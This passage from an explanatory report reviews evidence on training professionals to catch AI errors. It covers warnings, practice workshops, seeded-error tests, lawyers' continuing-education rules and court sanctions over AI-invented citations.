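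Two earlier experiments, which Puppart and Aru summarise, had better results. In 2021 Chiang and Yin reduced over-reliance with a short text warning people that an AI's performance drops on data unlike what it has seen before. In 2023 Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text on AI literacy reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Chiang and Yin's text may have worked because it told people when to be suspicious. Someone who has learned that a tool does worse on unfamiliar material can check whether the case in hand is unfamiliar. A general warning such as "ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes" doesn't help people decide which answers to doubt, because it applies equally to all of them.

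In Puppart and Aru's study, pupils who read the full text were more likely to say that they now knew how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. But *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found no correlation between how much students said they knew about AI and how they relied on it. An end-of-course feedback form is therefore poor evidence that anyone will check their work differently.

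### Warnings

The most encouraging result comes from a one-sentence warning, tested in the first experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In the experiment, 175 university students played doctors looking for a made-up disease and judged whether each picture of a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. A pretend AI labelled 60 pictures and got ten wrong, always on the same kind of sample.

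Students who first read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made mistakes on 13% of the ten pictures it got wrong, compared with 29% for students who had read nothing about its accuracy. The groups did about equally well where the AI was right, so the warned students caught more errors without rejecting more of its correct advice. In the checking formula, d rose from 71% to 87%.

A third group read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information, but these students made mistakes on 20% of the ten pictures. The gap between 13% and 20% could be chance, so it's weak evidence that stating an error rate works better than stating an accuracy rate. Even the difference between the warned and uninformed students was clear only in the later pictures, after the uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more.

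The uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, at 22% when the true figure was about 17%. They had noticed in general that the AI made errors but still accepted many of them, which is a problem for any rule that treats knowing a tool's error rate as enough.

In a second experiment, with 198 participants, a general warning that AI can be mistaken or biased also helped. But in a third, people given both the warning and the AI still made more errors than people given only the warning.

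Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, got a different result with a stronger instruction. They had 131 people sort either geometric shapes, using rules they had to work out, or pictures that might be real or AI-generated. The AI's advice was right about 80% of the time. Some participants got neutral instructions, and others were told to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice. Those told to be sceptical accepted 44% of the wrong advice and 85% of the correct advice, compared with 46% and 86% for the others. In a more detailed analysis, they benefited slightly less from correct advice and were not clearly better protected from wrong advice.

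The most likely reason for the difference is that Vicente and Matute's task was easy. Anyone who looked at the picture could see which colour was in the majority, and without the AI the students made very few mistakes. Working alone, Peters and Scharlau's participants did much worse at their task, at a level equivalent to about 68% correct for someone with no bias towards either answer. A warning can make people look again, but that helps only if they can recognise the error. The experiments also differed in their wording, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

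Studies of professional experience suggest the same thing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that residents further into their radiology training were less prone to automation bias, though it included only 20 residents. Knowing radiology seems to protect people from bad advice about mammograms, but only partly.

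Expertise can also make people reject good advice. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, where the AI was right 80% of the time, experienced tutors followed its wrong labels less often than novices did (66% versus 76%). But they also overruled it more often when it was right, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower (71% versus 75%).

A professional body could reasonably expect a warning to help a tax accountant more when checking a tax memo than when checking a translation. A firm loses almost nothing by stating the tool's error rate next to the tool as a warning, but the case for a half-day course on the same message is much weaker.

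### Practice with failures

Unlike explanation, practice might turn a vague doubt into a habit. For *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. It covered how language models work and fail, and the pupils also practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, trying it, judging the result and revising the prompt.

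Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils didn't know that half of the prompts left out something important. The trained group accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, and the untrained group 66.7%. Both groups accepted most of the good ones (74.4% and 79.2%). When trained pupils accepted a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, about twice as often as untrained pupils. The trained group was also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct, and scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 out of 20, against 10.3).

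It is less certain that the workshop made pupils better at telling good prompts from poor ones. Their sensitivity to the difference (d′) was 0.53 in the trained group and 0.28 in the other, a gap that could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly made pupils more likely to act when they noticed a problem. If so, it addressed the same problem found in *EduPanel*, where experts spotted errors but often did not change their own ratings.

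One reason for caution is that the school timetable decided which classes got the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. A further 27 pupils attended but missed the test. The test also came only two days after the workshop, while a surveyor might go a year between courses.

Practice probably needs feedback to work. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the right answer after each question, and within a few rounds they adjusted their reliance to the model's accuracy. The paper points out that people rarely get such quick feedback in real life, since they mostly ask AI about things they don't already know. A lawyer who accepts an AI tool's wrong description of a case may hear about the error from the other side months later, or never. In Becker and colleagues' image searches, planted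 targets with feedback also helped people find the real ones.

Exposure to errors alone may do very little to improve how people rely on AI. In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, the accuracy of the AI's advice fell as low as 45% for a stretch. Participants noticed and said they trusted the AI less, but afterwards they performed no better with the advice than before. Similarly, an employee may talk more sceptically about a chatbot after several bad experiences with it and still be no better at catching its next mistake.

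### Teaching a tool's particular errors

Training can also teach people where a specific tool goes wrong. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) proposed a training phase in which people work through selected examples and find out after each one how they and the AI did, so that they could later compare new cases with the examples they remembered. Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, replaced the remembered examples with written rules. Their software looked for groups of cases where relying on the AI was a good or bad idea, then described each group in words.

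The teaching made people more accurate at classifying images with help from a vision model, but it did not help them answer multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* and found two likely reasons.

One was that the rules were inaccurate. When Stringham and colleagues ran the software on models whose weak spots they already knew, its descriptions matched those weak spots only moderately well, with a best average score of 3.25 out of 5. Showing a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often worked better.

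The other was that Mozannar and colleagues had measured success by counting how many questions people got right with the AI's help. But someone can learn that the AI is bad at statistics, correctly decide not to trust it on a statistics question, and still get it wrong because they are bad at statistics too. So Stringham and colleagues asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question. After learning the rules, 18 of 20 participants were better at predicting where the AI would fail.

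This is good news for professionals, who can often get help elsewhere with a question they can't answer, as long as they know not to trust the tool. But the study was small, had no untrained comparison group, and used the same 20 questions before and after the teaching. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Some still did poorly after the teaching, with scores as low as 25%.

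Participants also seem to have applied the rules to questions they didn't clearly cover. Their accuracy at predicting the AI's failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. An auditor who has learned that a tool struggles with "complex leases" could make the same mistake by distrusting it on a long but ordinary lease and trusting it on a short one with an odd clause.

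Stringham and colleagues suggest two measures for deciding which error patterns are worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the tool's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs that fit the pattern divided by the number of correct outputs that fit it. Suppose a tool summarizes 1,000 leases and gets 50 wrong. Sixty of the leases have handwritten amendments, and the tool gets 20 of those wrong and 40 right. The pattern has a coverage of 40% and an error ratio of 0.5. A warning about handwritten amendments would be well worth giving, because reading just 60 leases closely would catch 40% of the errors.

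Better tools may leave fewer such patterns to teach. On a set of 4,900 school maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five types of problem with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The later GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Both models are now old, but if the trend has continued, most of a current model's errors will fall outside any short list a firm could teach. Any such list may also go out of date when the provider changes the model.

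### The kinds of training compared

Four of these experiments report how often trained and untrained people accepted good and bad material, so their results can be compared on the same scale. The last column estimates appropriate reliance for a tool that is right 80% of the time.

| Training | Experiment | Correct advice accepted, untrained → trained | Wrong advice accepted, untrained → trained | Appropriate reliance at 80% accuracy |
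|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory text | Puppart and Aru | 81% → 63% | 56% → 49% | 74% → 61% |
| Instruction to be sceptical | Peters and Scharlau | 86% → 85% | 46% → 44% | 79% → 79% |
| Stated error rate | Vicente and Matute, first experiment | 99% → 98% | 29% → 13% | 93% → 96% |
| Workshop with practice | Clerc and colleagues (prompts, not answers) | 79% → 74% | 67% → 52% | 70% → 69% |

The workshop's figures depend heavily on the mix of good and bad prompts. In the test, where half the prompts were bad, trained pupils made the right choice about 61% of the time and untrained pupils about 56%. That advantage would disappear if 80% of the prompts were good. This calculation leaves out the follow-up questions, which may have been the most useful thing the pupils learned.

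This evidence gives firms no good reason to expect a lecture or an explanatory text to raise d by itself. A warning that includes a number is worth giving to people who know the subject well enough to spot the errors. Practice looks more promising than explanation, particularly for getting people to act on their doubts, but it probably has to include the right answers. Teaching people a tool's particular errors can help them predict when it will fail, but nobody has yet shown that this improves work done with a current language model.

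No one in these four experiments, or in Stringham and colleagues' study, took part as a licensed professional doing their own job. They were mostly pupils, students and online volunteers with little at stake. A lawyer facing sanctions might take a warning more seriously, or might already have heard it so often that it has no effect.

A professional body could test whether training changes how people rely on AI at little extra cost, because large courses rarely train everyone on the same day. It could randomly assign people to attend in January or March, then give everyone the same test in February, when only the January group would have been trained. It would need about 170 people in each group to reliably detect a fall from 60% to 45% in the share of wrong advice accepted if each person saw one planted error, and fewer if each saw several.

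## How to teach and test this knowledge

If a firm has to train its staff on AI, the experiments on training give it more reason to build a course from the mistakes its own tools make than to buy a lecture. Many professionals have had neither kind of training. Business Quarter's *Accountants embrace AI as training lags* (2026) reports an international survey in which 83% of working chartered accountants used AI at least weekly, while fewer than half of respondents had received AI training through their organisation.

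### Building the course

Suppose the law firm with the 1,000 leases wants to train ten junior lawyers to review the summaries. It should first choose a few tools and tasks, favouring those that people use most and those where a missed error does the most harm. Half a day on the lease summariser and the firm's research tool will probably help more than half a day on generative AI in general.

The firm then collects real errors. Some will come from the leases that its lawyers read in full to test the tool, and others from staff, clients and courts. A good tool may make few errors, since a 1% error rate yields only about three in 300 leases. The firm can find more by running the tool on awkward documents, such as scanned leases with handwritten amendments. It can also copy the pattern of a real error. If the tool once dropped a break clause that sat in a schedule, the trainer can delete a similar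 clause from an accurate summary of another lease. The copies need to be realistic, like the planted targets that helped in Becker and colleagues' image searches. The trainer should also keep some correct summaries that look wrong, such as one that reports a strange but genuine clause.

Next, the lawyers review a set of summaries with the leases beside them, in about the time they would normally have. They mark each statement they would change and say why. Marking statements works better than accepting or rejecting whole summaries, because a summary can be right about the rent and wrong about the break clause.

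After each summary, the trainer shows the relevant clause and the check that would have found the error. The trainer also tells people when they have flagged a correct statement. Hayden and colleagues suggest combining practice cases with a teacher-led debriefing for medical students, though they haven't tested whether the debriefing helps.

When the firm retests the tool after a model change, the trainer drops the errors that no longer occur and adds any new ones. Staff who have already taken the course may need only half an hour on what changed. Sole practitioners would find it harder to test themselves, because they would know where they had planted the errors. Two small practices could swap tests, or a professional body could keep a shared pool of them.

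### The seeded-error test

A quiz about language models tests what people remember. In a seeded-error test, the firm plants known mistakes in AI output and counts how many a person catches. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance as a behavior rather than a feeling or attitude, and propose planted-error studies as one way to measure it. The share of errors caught is also an estimate of d, the reviewer's catch rate.

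Short tests give unreliable results. If a person catches each error with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least m out of n errors is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = m to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors out of n.

| Planted errors | Pass mark | Chance of passing for someone who catches 50% | Chance of passing for someone who catches 80% |
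|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 74% |
| 10 | 8 | 5% | 68% |
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 88% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 63% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 91% |
| 30 | 20 | 5% | 97% |

A test with ten errors and a pass mark of eight fails nearly everyone who catches half of errors, but it also fails about a third of those who catch 80%. Doubling the number of errors and keeping the pass mark at 80% fails slightly more of the better reviewers, because their true catch rate equals the pass mark and bad luck can easily put them below it. The pass mark should fall between the catch rates of the two groups that the test has to separate. With 20 errors and a pass mark of 14, the weaker reviewers pass 6% of the time and the better ones 91%.

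Retakes make the test easier to pass by luck. Someone who catches half of errors has a 5% chance of catching at least eight out of ten on one attempt, but about a 16% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, even if each attempt uses new errors.

One person's score is still rough. Someone who catches 14 of 20 errors could have a true rate from about 46% to 88%. The average across a firm is much more precise. If 30 people catch 420 of 600 errors, their average rate is about 70%, give or take four points, or somewhat more because they all saw the same errors. So the test is better for estimating how much checking a firm needs than for ranking its staff.

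The test also has to include several types of error. Suppose the 20 errors consist of five invented sources, five misreported sources, five omissions and five details taken from the wrong document. A lawyer who never notices an omission but catches everything else scores 15 and passes. The firm can prevent this by also requiring lawyers to catch at least two of the five errors of each type. A lawyer with an 80% chance of catching each error would meet that requirement 97% of the time.

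If every item contained an error, a person could pass by rejecting everything, so the test also needs correct items and a limit on how many of them a person can wrongly flag. The firm might use 60 short summaries, 20 with one planted error each and 40 with none, and let each person wrongly flag at most four. Someone who typically flags 5% of correct summaries would stay within that limit 95% of the time, while someone who typically flags 25% would stay within it only 2% of the time. A single combined mark would be less informative, because a person who accepted all 60 without reading them would score 67%.

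People should be free to look things up during the test, as they are at work, so the firm should score only the final decision. Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend tracking whether people open the sources, since a good score with little checking can still indicate over-reliance.

The test probably overstates how many errors people catch in ordinary work, where far fewer than one summary in three contains an error and errors are therefore easier to miss. To get a more realistic figure, a firm could plant 20 errors among the 1,000 summaries a team reviews in a year. It would have to tell staff about this, keep a list of the planted errors and remove each one before the work goes out.

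### The hours that lawyers must complete

At three minutes per summary, the 60-item test would take three hours, which is as much technology training as Florida requires of its lawyers every three years.

Most regulators of lawyers count hours of required continuing education. Florida became the first state to require technology training in 2016, and North Carolina the second in 2018, according to LawNext (2018). Florida lawyers now need 30 hours every three years, including at least three in approved technology courses, according to The Florida Bar's *General CLE Info & Requirements*. North Carolina first required one hour of technology training a year. It now requires at least one hour every two years, out of a total of 24, according to the North Carolina State Bar's *Continuing Legal Education Requirements*.

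New Jersey's requirement is the newest and mentions AI by name. The state's Supreme Court adopted it after considering proposals on the risks of AI and other new technology, according to New Jersey Courts' *Attorney Responsibilities as to Cybersecurity & Emerging Technologies* (2025). From January 1, 2027, lawyers will need one credit every two years in "technology-related subjects". New Jersey Courts' *Notice and Order* (2026) defines these to include generative AI, but also cybersecurity and electronic evidence, so a lawyer could comply without studying AI. Lawyers will first report compliance in early 2028.

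None of these three states reserves an hour for AI alone. Esquire Solutions' *New Jersey High Court Calls for CLE on Artificial Intelligence* names California, New York and the US Virgin Islands as the other jurisdictions with technology education mandates. New Jersey's is the only new technology credit in *2026 CLE Rule Changes* (Peña, 2026), a running list kept by the course provider Lawline. According to The Law Reporters' *California State Weighs Rule to Make AI Training Mandatory in Law Schools*, a California State Bar committee has discussed adding the "capabilities, and limitations" of AI to the practical training required at 25 law schools that the American Bar Association doesn't accredit.

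These are small amounts of training. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial spent 20 hours on AI. At the minimum rate, a Florida lawyer would take 20 years to reach that total, and a North Carolina lawyer would take 40.

The records also contain very little about what anyone learned. Florida lawyers report their own compliance online, and New Jersey lawyers certify theirs. In Illinois, course providers report each lawyer's hours and issue a certificate of attendance under the Illinois Supreme Court's *Amended Rule 795* (2026). The Supreme Court of Texas' *Order Amending Article XII of the State Bar Rules* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, keeps an existing provision that examinations "must not be required". The Texas accrediting committee therefore couldn't make a seeded-error test a condition of credit, though a course provider could presumably still offer one.

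The Illinois rule could also discourage firms from teaching with their own mistakes, because it gives no credit for in-house discussion of "the handling of specific cases". A firm there would be wise to remove the client's details and present each error as a general example.

### Whether continuing education changes practice

The best evidence on continuing education comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Continuing education meetings and workshops*, a 2021 review by Forsetlund and colleagues, covers 215 randomised trials with more than 28,000 health professionals. Compared with no training, courses and workshops raised compliance with recommended practice by an average of 6.79 percentage points. So if half of doctors followed a guideline without a course, about 57% would follow it with one. The median effect was 4 points, and the middle half of results ranged from 0.29 to 13. Patient outcomes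 improved by 3.3 points on average, with a median of only 0.1.

The trials provide less evidence about which kind of course works. According to *Effective in-service training design and delivery*, a 2007 meta-analysis of 31 studies by Mansouri and Lockyer found larger effects when teaching was interactive, used several methods and took place in small groups from one discipline. But Cochrane found only a handful of trials that directly compared interactive teaching with lectures, and rated the certainty of their evidence as very low. Its comparisons across trials linked lectures with larger effects. The main evidence for practising on planted errors is therefore the experiments with AI and image searches, not a general rule that workshops work better than lectures.

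Other patterns in the review may still help with course design. Effects tended to be larger when courses gave feedback and set goals, when the behaviour was simple, and when the aim was to increase a behaviour rather than reduce one. That evidence favours the instruction "open every case you cite" over "don't trust the tool". However, skills training was linked with smaller effects, which counts somewhat against practice. These patterns all come from comparisons between trials, so they are only suggestive.

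The review's search for trials dates from November 2016, so it contains nothing on generative AI, and following a guideline is a different task from spotting a mistake. If a course did raise the share of errors caught by about 7 percentage points, it could pay for itself. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 lease summaries contain an error, and the ten lawyers would catch half of them without training. If they caught 57% instead, they would prevent another 1.4 errors but still miss about nine of the 20. At the earlier estimate of $5,000 per error, that would save $7,000, while three hours of the lawyers' time would cost $3,600.

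### The KPMG Australia case

KPMG Australia trained and tested its staff on AI, and a partner used AI to answer a test question. According to HCAMag's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach*, the partner, a registered company auditor, took the mandatory course in July 2025. The test was open-book, and the course materials recommended downloading a reference manual, but the firm barred staff from uploading materials to AI tools. The partner uploaded the manual to an AI tool and had it answer the question.

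A KPMG partner in Australia used AI to pass a test on AI. The firm's monitoring detected this in August, and the partner was fined A$10,000 and had to retake the test (The Irish Times, *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test*, 2026). Without the monitoring, KPMG would have recorded only that the partner completed the course and passed.

The partner's conduct shows that a pass on this kind of test may be weak evidence about the person who took it, because a chatbot could answer at least one question from the manual. It doesn't show how well the partner checks AI output in an audit, since the rule they broke was about taking tests. KPMG found 28 cases of AI misuse in that financial year up to February 2026. That is few for a firm that runs more than 20,000 internal tests a year, but it includes only the people who were caught.

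People cheated on such tests before generative AI. Ho reports in *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors* that the regulator fined the firm $450,000 in September 2021 because its auditors had cheated on internal training tests. AI has made it easier to cheat alone. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, the world's largest accounting body, scrapped remote exams in late 2025 because its safeguards couldn't keep up with cheating.

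A seeded-error test can allow any AI tools that people may use at work. Someone who copied the flags of the GPT-5 checking agent that Liu and colleagues tested would catch most of the planted errors, but would probably exceed the limit on flagging correct items. If a newer checker stayed within the limits on both missed errors and false alarms, the firm should consider giving it to everyone, then test what reviewers add to its results.

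The firm should record detailed test results, not just a pass. An entry might read "lease summariser, January version: 16 of 20 errors caught, including 1 of 5 omissions; 2 of 40 correct summaries flagged". From this entry, a supervisor would know to have someone else check for missing clauses.

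## How courts and regulators judge compliance, and what the error record shows

A professional who knows nothing about an AI tool but happens to get good output from it will almost never face discipline. Courts and regulators usually start from a visible mistake, such as a fake case in a brief, and ask how it got there. They rarely test what the person knew about the tool. Most of the evidence comes from courts, because lawyers' mistakes there become public.

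### What one judge asked

In 2024 Marcia Crone, a federal judge in Texas, sanctioned a lawyer who had cited fake cases in a dispute with the tyre company Goodyear. The passage of the order quoted by eDiscovery Today (2024) covers four things:

- whether the lawyer had read the cases he cited
- whether he had confirmed that they existed and were valid
- what legal research he had done before filing
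- whether he withdrew or corrected the document once Goodyear raised the problem.

He had not read or confirmed the cases, and Crone couldn't tell what research he had done. She called his silence after Goodyear's warning "deafening". None of these criticisms depends on what he knew about language models.

Crone still ordered him to pay a penalty and take a course on generative AI. The course makes sense if he skipped the reading because he didn't know a chatbot could invent cases, but it doesn't address the problem if he skipped it because he was busy.

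Other judges have based sanctions on what the lawyer did. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney’s AI Mistakes* (2025) reports that a state judge told a lawyer who blamed AI for bogus quotations that she was "pinning my sanctions on your signature".

Honesty after the mistake comes to light can change the penalty considerably. According to Coale's *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* for fake citations and evasive answers about them. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes the court as writing that it would probably have been more lenient had she been more forthcoming. Vaquill AI also describes a Colorado lawyer who found the fake cases in his filing before a hearing, didn't tell the court, and falsely blamed an intern.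 He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days.

Quietly deleting fake citations doesn't count as admitting the error. In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers removed invented citations but kept the statements of law they had supported. The court called this a coverup. By Vaquill AI's count, the case has produced the largest financial penalty for an American lawyer's AI errors, $110,204.38, though that figure may include the other side's legal fees.

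### When knowledge of the tool matters

Lawyers could once plausibly say they didn't know that AI invents things. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), judges have become more willing to impose large penalties as more people learn that it does. Garner, who writes on legal language, thinks a bad citation used to suggest carelessness but now suggests that the lawyer relied on a machine instead of their own judgment.

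Some errors are still attributed to ignorance about a particular product. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm whose AI platform produced citations to cases that didn't exist. She said she thought the platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. If so, knowing how the platform could fail would have prevented the error, because she would have had a reason to check the citations herself.

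Courts have reacted differently to lawyers who trusted a reputable legal product. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a January 2026 entry in Charlotin's tracker, a declaration cited a Wisconsin case that didn't exist. The judge attributed the error to reliance on Bloomberg Law and refused sanctions because the conduct was neither reckless nor in bad faith. But in an April case involving Westlaw's CoCounsel, the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Lawyers would therefore be unwise to rely on a product's reputation as a defence.

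### Whether guidance is enough

In *Ayinde* (2025), the English High Court dealt with two cases in which lawyers had put false authorities before a court. The judges concluded that the AI guidance professional bodies had already published was not enough on its own, and that more had to be done to make lawyers follow it. They called on regulators, managing partners and heads of chambers (the leaders of barristers' offices) to take practical measures, and warned that courts would in future ask whether those leaders had done so. A court that did ask would examine training and supervision as well as the faulty document, though its inquiry would still start from that document.

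False citations have continued to appear in UK cases since then. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, by the barrister Lee (2026), lists 76 confirmed or suspected cases up to September 3. Eight weeks later, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100. The rise fits the judges' doubts about guidance, but it could also reflect more AI use or more people looking for errors.

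### Certification

Some courts now require filers to confirm that they have checked their filings. On November 20, 2026, the Tenth Circuit, in Denver, became the first U.S. federal appeals court to adopt such a rule for AI. From January 1, 2027, lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026).

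The Russian legal news agency РАПСИ reports in *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026) that the filer must make sure that each authority exists, that citations and quotations are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments. The case record must also support the filer's factual claims.

If a filing breaks the rule, the court can treat the affected issue as waived, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or affirm the decision under appeal. It can also impose fines, order payment of the opponent's costs and begin disciplinary proceedings. It may sanction the lawyer who signed, the client or both. Waiver and dismissal can hurt a client who had a good argument but no way to check the brief.

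Critics say courts don't need special rules for AI. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit proposed requiring filers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had reviewed everything it generated, according to Strench (2023). The court dropped the plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* makes the same argument, noting that the judge in *Mata* imposed sanctions without an AI rule.

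The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, agreed that lawyers already had to check their filings, but said the court kept seeing breaches involving AI, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). The critics are probably right that the rule adds little to lawyers' duties, but it does remind lawyers of them just before they file, much like the one-sentence warning that helped students in Vicente and Matute's first experiment. Anyone who looks up a case can also easily tell if it is missing. Lawyers may stop noticing the certificate, though, once they have signed it a few dozen times. Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn predicted in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that some lawyers would certify that they understand AI's unreliability and then file fake cases anyway.

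Florida's rule is narrower. On May 28, 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended the rule on what a signature means in No. SC2026-0673, *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026). Under the amendment, anyone who signs a filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The sanctions include reprimand, contempt and striking the document, according to Walter's *Rules Round-Up*. Insurance Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on June 15 and also covers people without a lawyer. In a separate order (2026), the Florida Supreme Court explained that the statewide rule removes the need for local courts' own AI certificates.

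"Accurately cited" is ambiguous. A lawyer might give the right name, volume and page for a real case that doesn't support the point, and argue that the citation is accurate. The Tenth Circuit's requirement that decisions support the arguments makes that claim harder to defend.

A rule that covers only legal authorities also misses invented facts, which can appear in a brief whose case citations are all genuine. KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT* describes a New Mexico murder appeal in which the defence lawyer's brief contained police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had made up. Connecticut's judges require filers to verify AI-produced evidence as well as citations, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule* (2026) requires someone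 responsible for the document to verify every part that AI produced or modified.

New York's courts go further. Their Part 161 rule requires lawyers and parties who plan to use AI to understand its capabilities and limitations, as well as to make sure that what they submit is accurate, according to Black (2026), in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*. A judge there could in principle ask a lawyer to explain how the tool fails even if the lawyer had checked the citations, but the question is more likely to come up only after someone discovers a fake case.

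### When the other side makes the mistake

In May 2026 Virginia's ethics committee proposed an opinion on lawyers' duties when an opponent's filing contains AI errors. Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) lists two issues: whether competence and diligence require a lawyer to find misstatements in the opponent's filing and tell the court, and when a lawyer with reliable information about such errors must report the opponent to the state bar. The committee took comments until July 10.

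Opposing lawyers already catch many fake cases, and have good reason to look for them. Bloomberg Law describes an Illinois firm and one of its partners who had to pay a combined $59,500 to the law firm that found their fake citations. But a duty to check the other side's citations would cost clients money. At eight minutes each, checking 30 citations takes four hours, and the client paying for those hours may have done nothing wrong. The case is stronger for a duty to tell the court about an error a lawyer has already noticed, since that costs very little.

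### Training as a sanction, and repeat offenders

Judges sometimes order training, as Crone did, but usually don't. One version of Charlotin's tracker lists 50 decisions from January 9 to 23, 2026. Of these, 21 involved lawyers, and only one of those entries, for a Georgia appeal, mentions a course. In a Florida case, the judge made the lawyer pay $7,000 and speak to bar associations or law students about the experience. A California judge had a lawyer's staff read the transcript of the hearing where the problem came up.

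Nobody seems to have studied whether lawyers who receive such orders check their work better afterwards. Repeat offenders give some reason to doubt that they do. Five lawyers account for about 12 of the 114 American cases that Pfefferkorn analysed. Four appeared twice, and the fifth appeared in four cases within 30 days. These aren't necessarily relapses, because a lawyer may have filed several bad briefs before any judge noticed the first.

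Two other lawyers clearly knew of the error before they repeated it. *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* (Melendez, 2026) reports that the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had learned that he had cited an invented precedent, promised not to do it again, and then cited more cases that didn't exist. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the opening brief cited six fake cases. After the other side pointed them out, the lawyer filed more, for a total of 23 fake citations.

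Both lawyers had been told directly that their own citations were fake, so another lecture on hallucination would have taught them nothing new. A judge might do better to require such lawyers to attach a copy of every cited case to each filing, with the supporting passage marked. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit suspended the lawyers for six months and imposed two years of certification on their firm, according to Vaquill AI.

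### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, who teaches law in Paris, started his tracker in April 2025 because he had little data on how common AI hallucinations were in court. It covers decisions in which a court discussed AI use more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

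The total therefore includes errors by people without lawyers and cases that brought no sanction. Of the 50 January decisions, 28 involved people representing themselves and 20 ended in at most a warning. By Vaquill AI's count in October 2026, 587 of the American entries involved a lawyer, and 116 of those recorded a professional sanction. Where there was a financial penalty, the median was $3,000.

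| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 712 |
| About the end of January 2026 | 912 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |
| Late November 2026 | 2,334 |

The total number of cases in the database tripled in under a year, but *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the number of new cases per quarter is decreasing. There were 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November.

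It is harder to say whether the decrease is real. Each case has a date when someone filed the document, a date when the court issued its decision, and a date when Charlotin added the case to his database. The database grew by 1,622 cases between late December and late November, but the quarterly figures add up to only 1,390. The quarterly figures therefore can't be counting cases by the date he added them, and most likely count them by the date of the decision. The other 232 would then be decisions from 2025 or earlier that he added late, and his count for those years would have grown by about a third after they had ended.

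The 2026 figures will presumably grow too, especially for the latest quarters. By late November, Charlotin had had almost eight months to find decisions from the first quarter but less than eight weeks to find those from the third. The third-quarter count is 19% below the first, a gap that 86 late additions would close. The fourth-quarter count is even less complete. A fairer comparison would count, for each quarter, only the cases he entered within eight weeks of its end.

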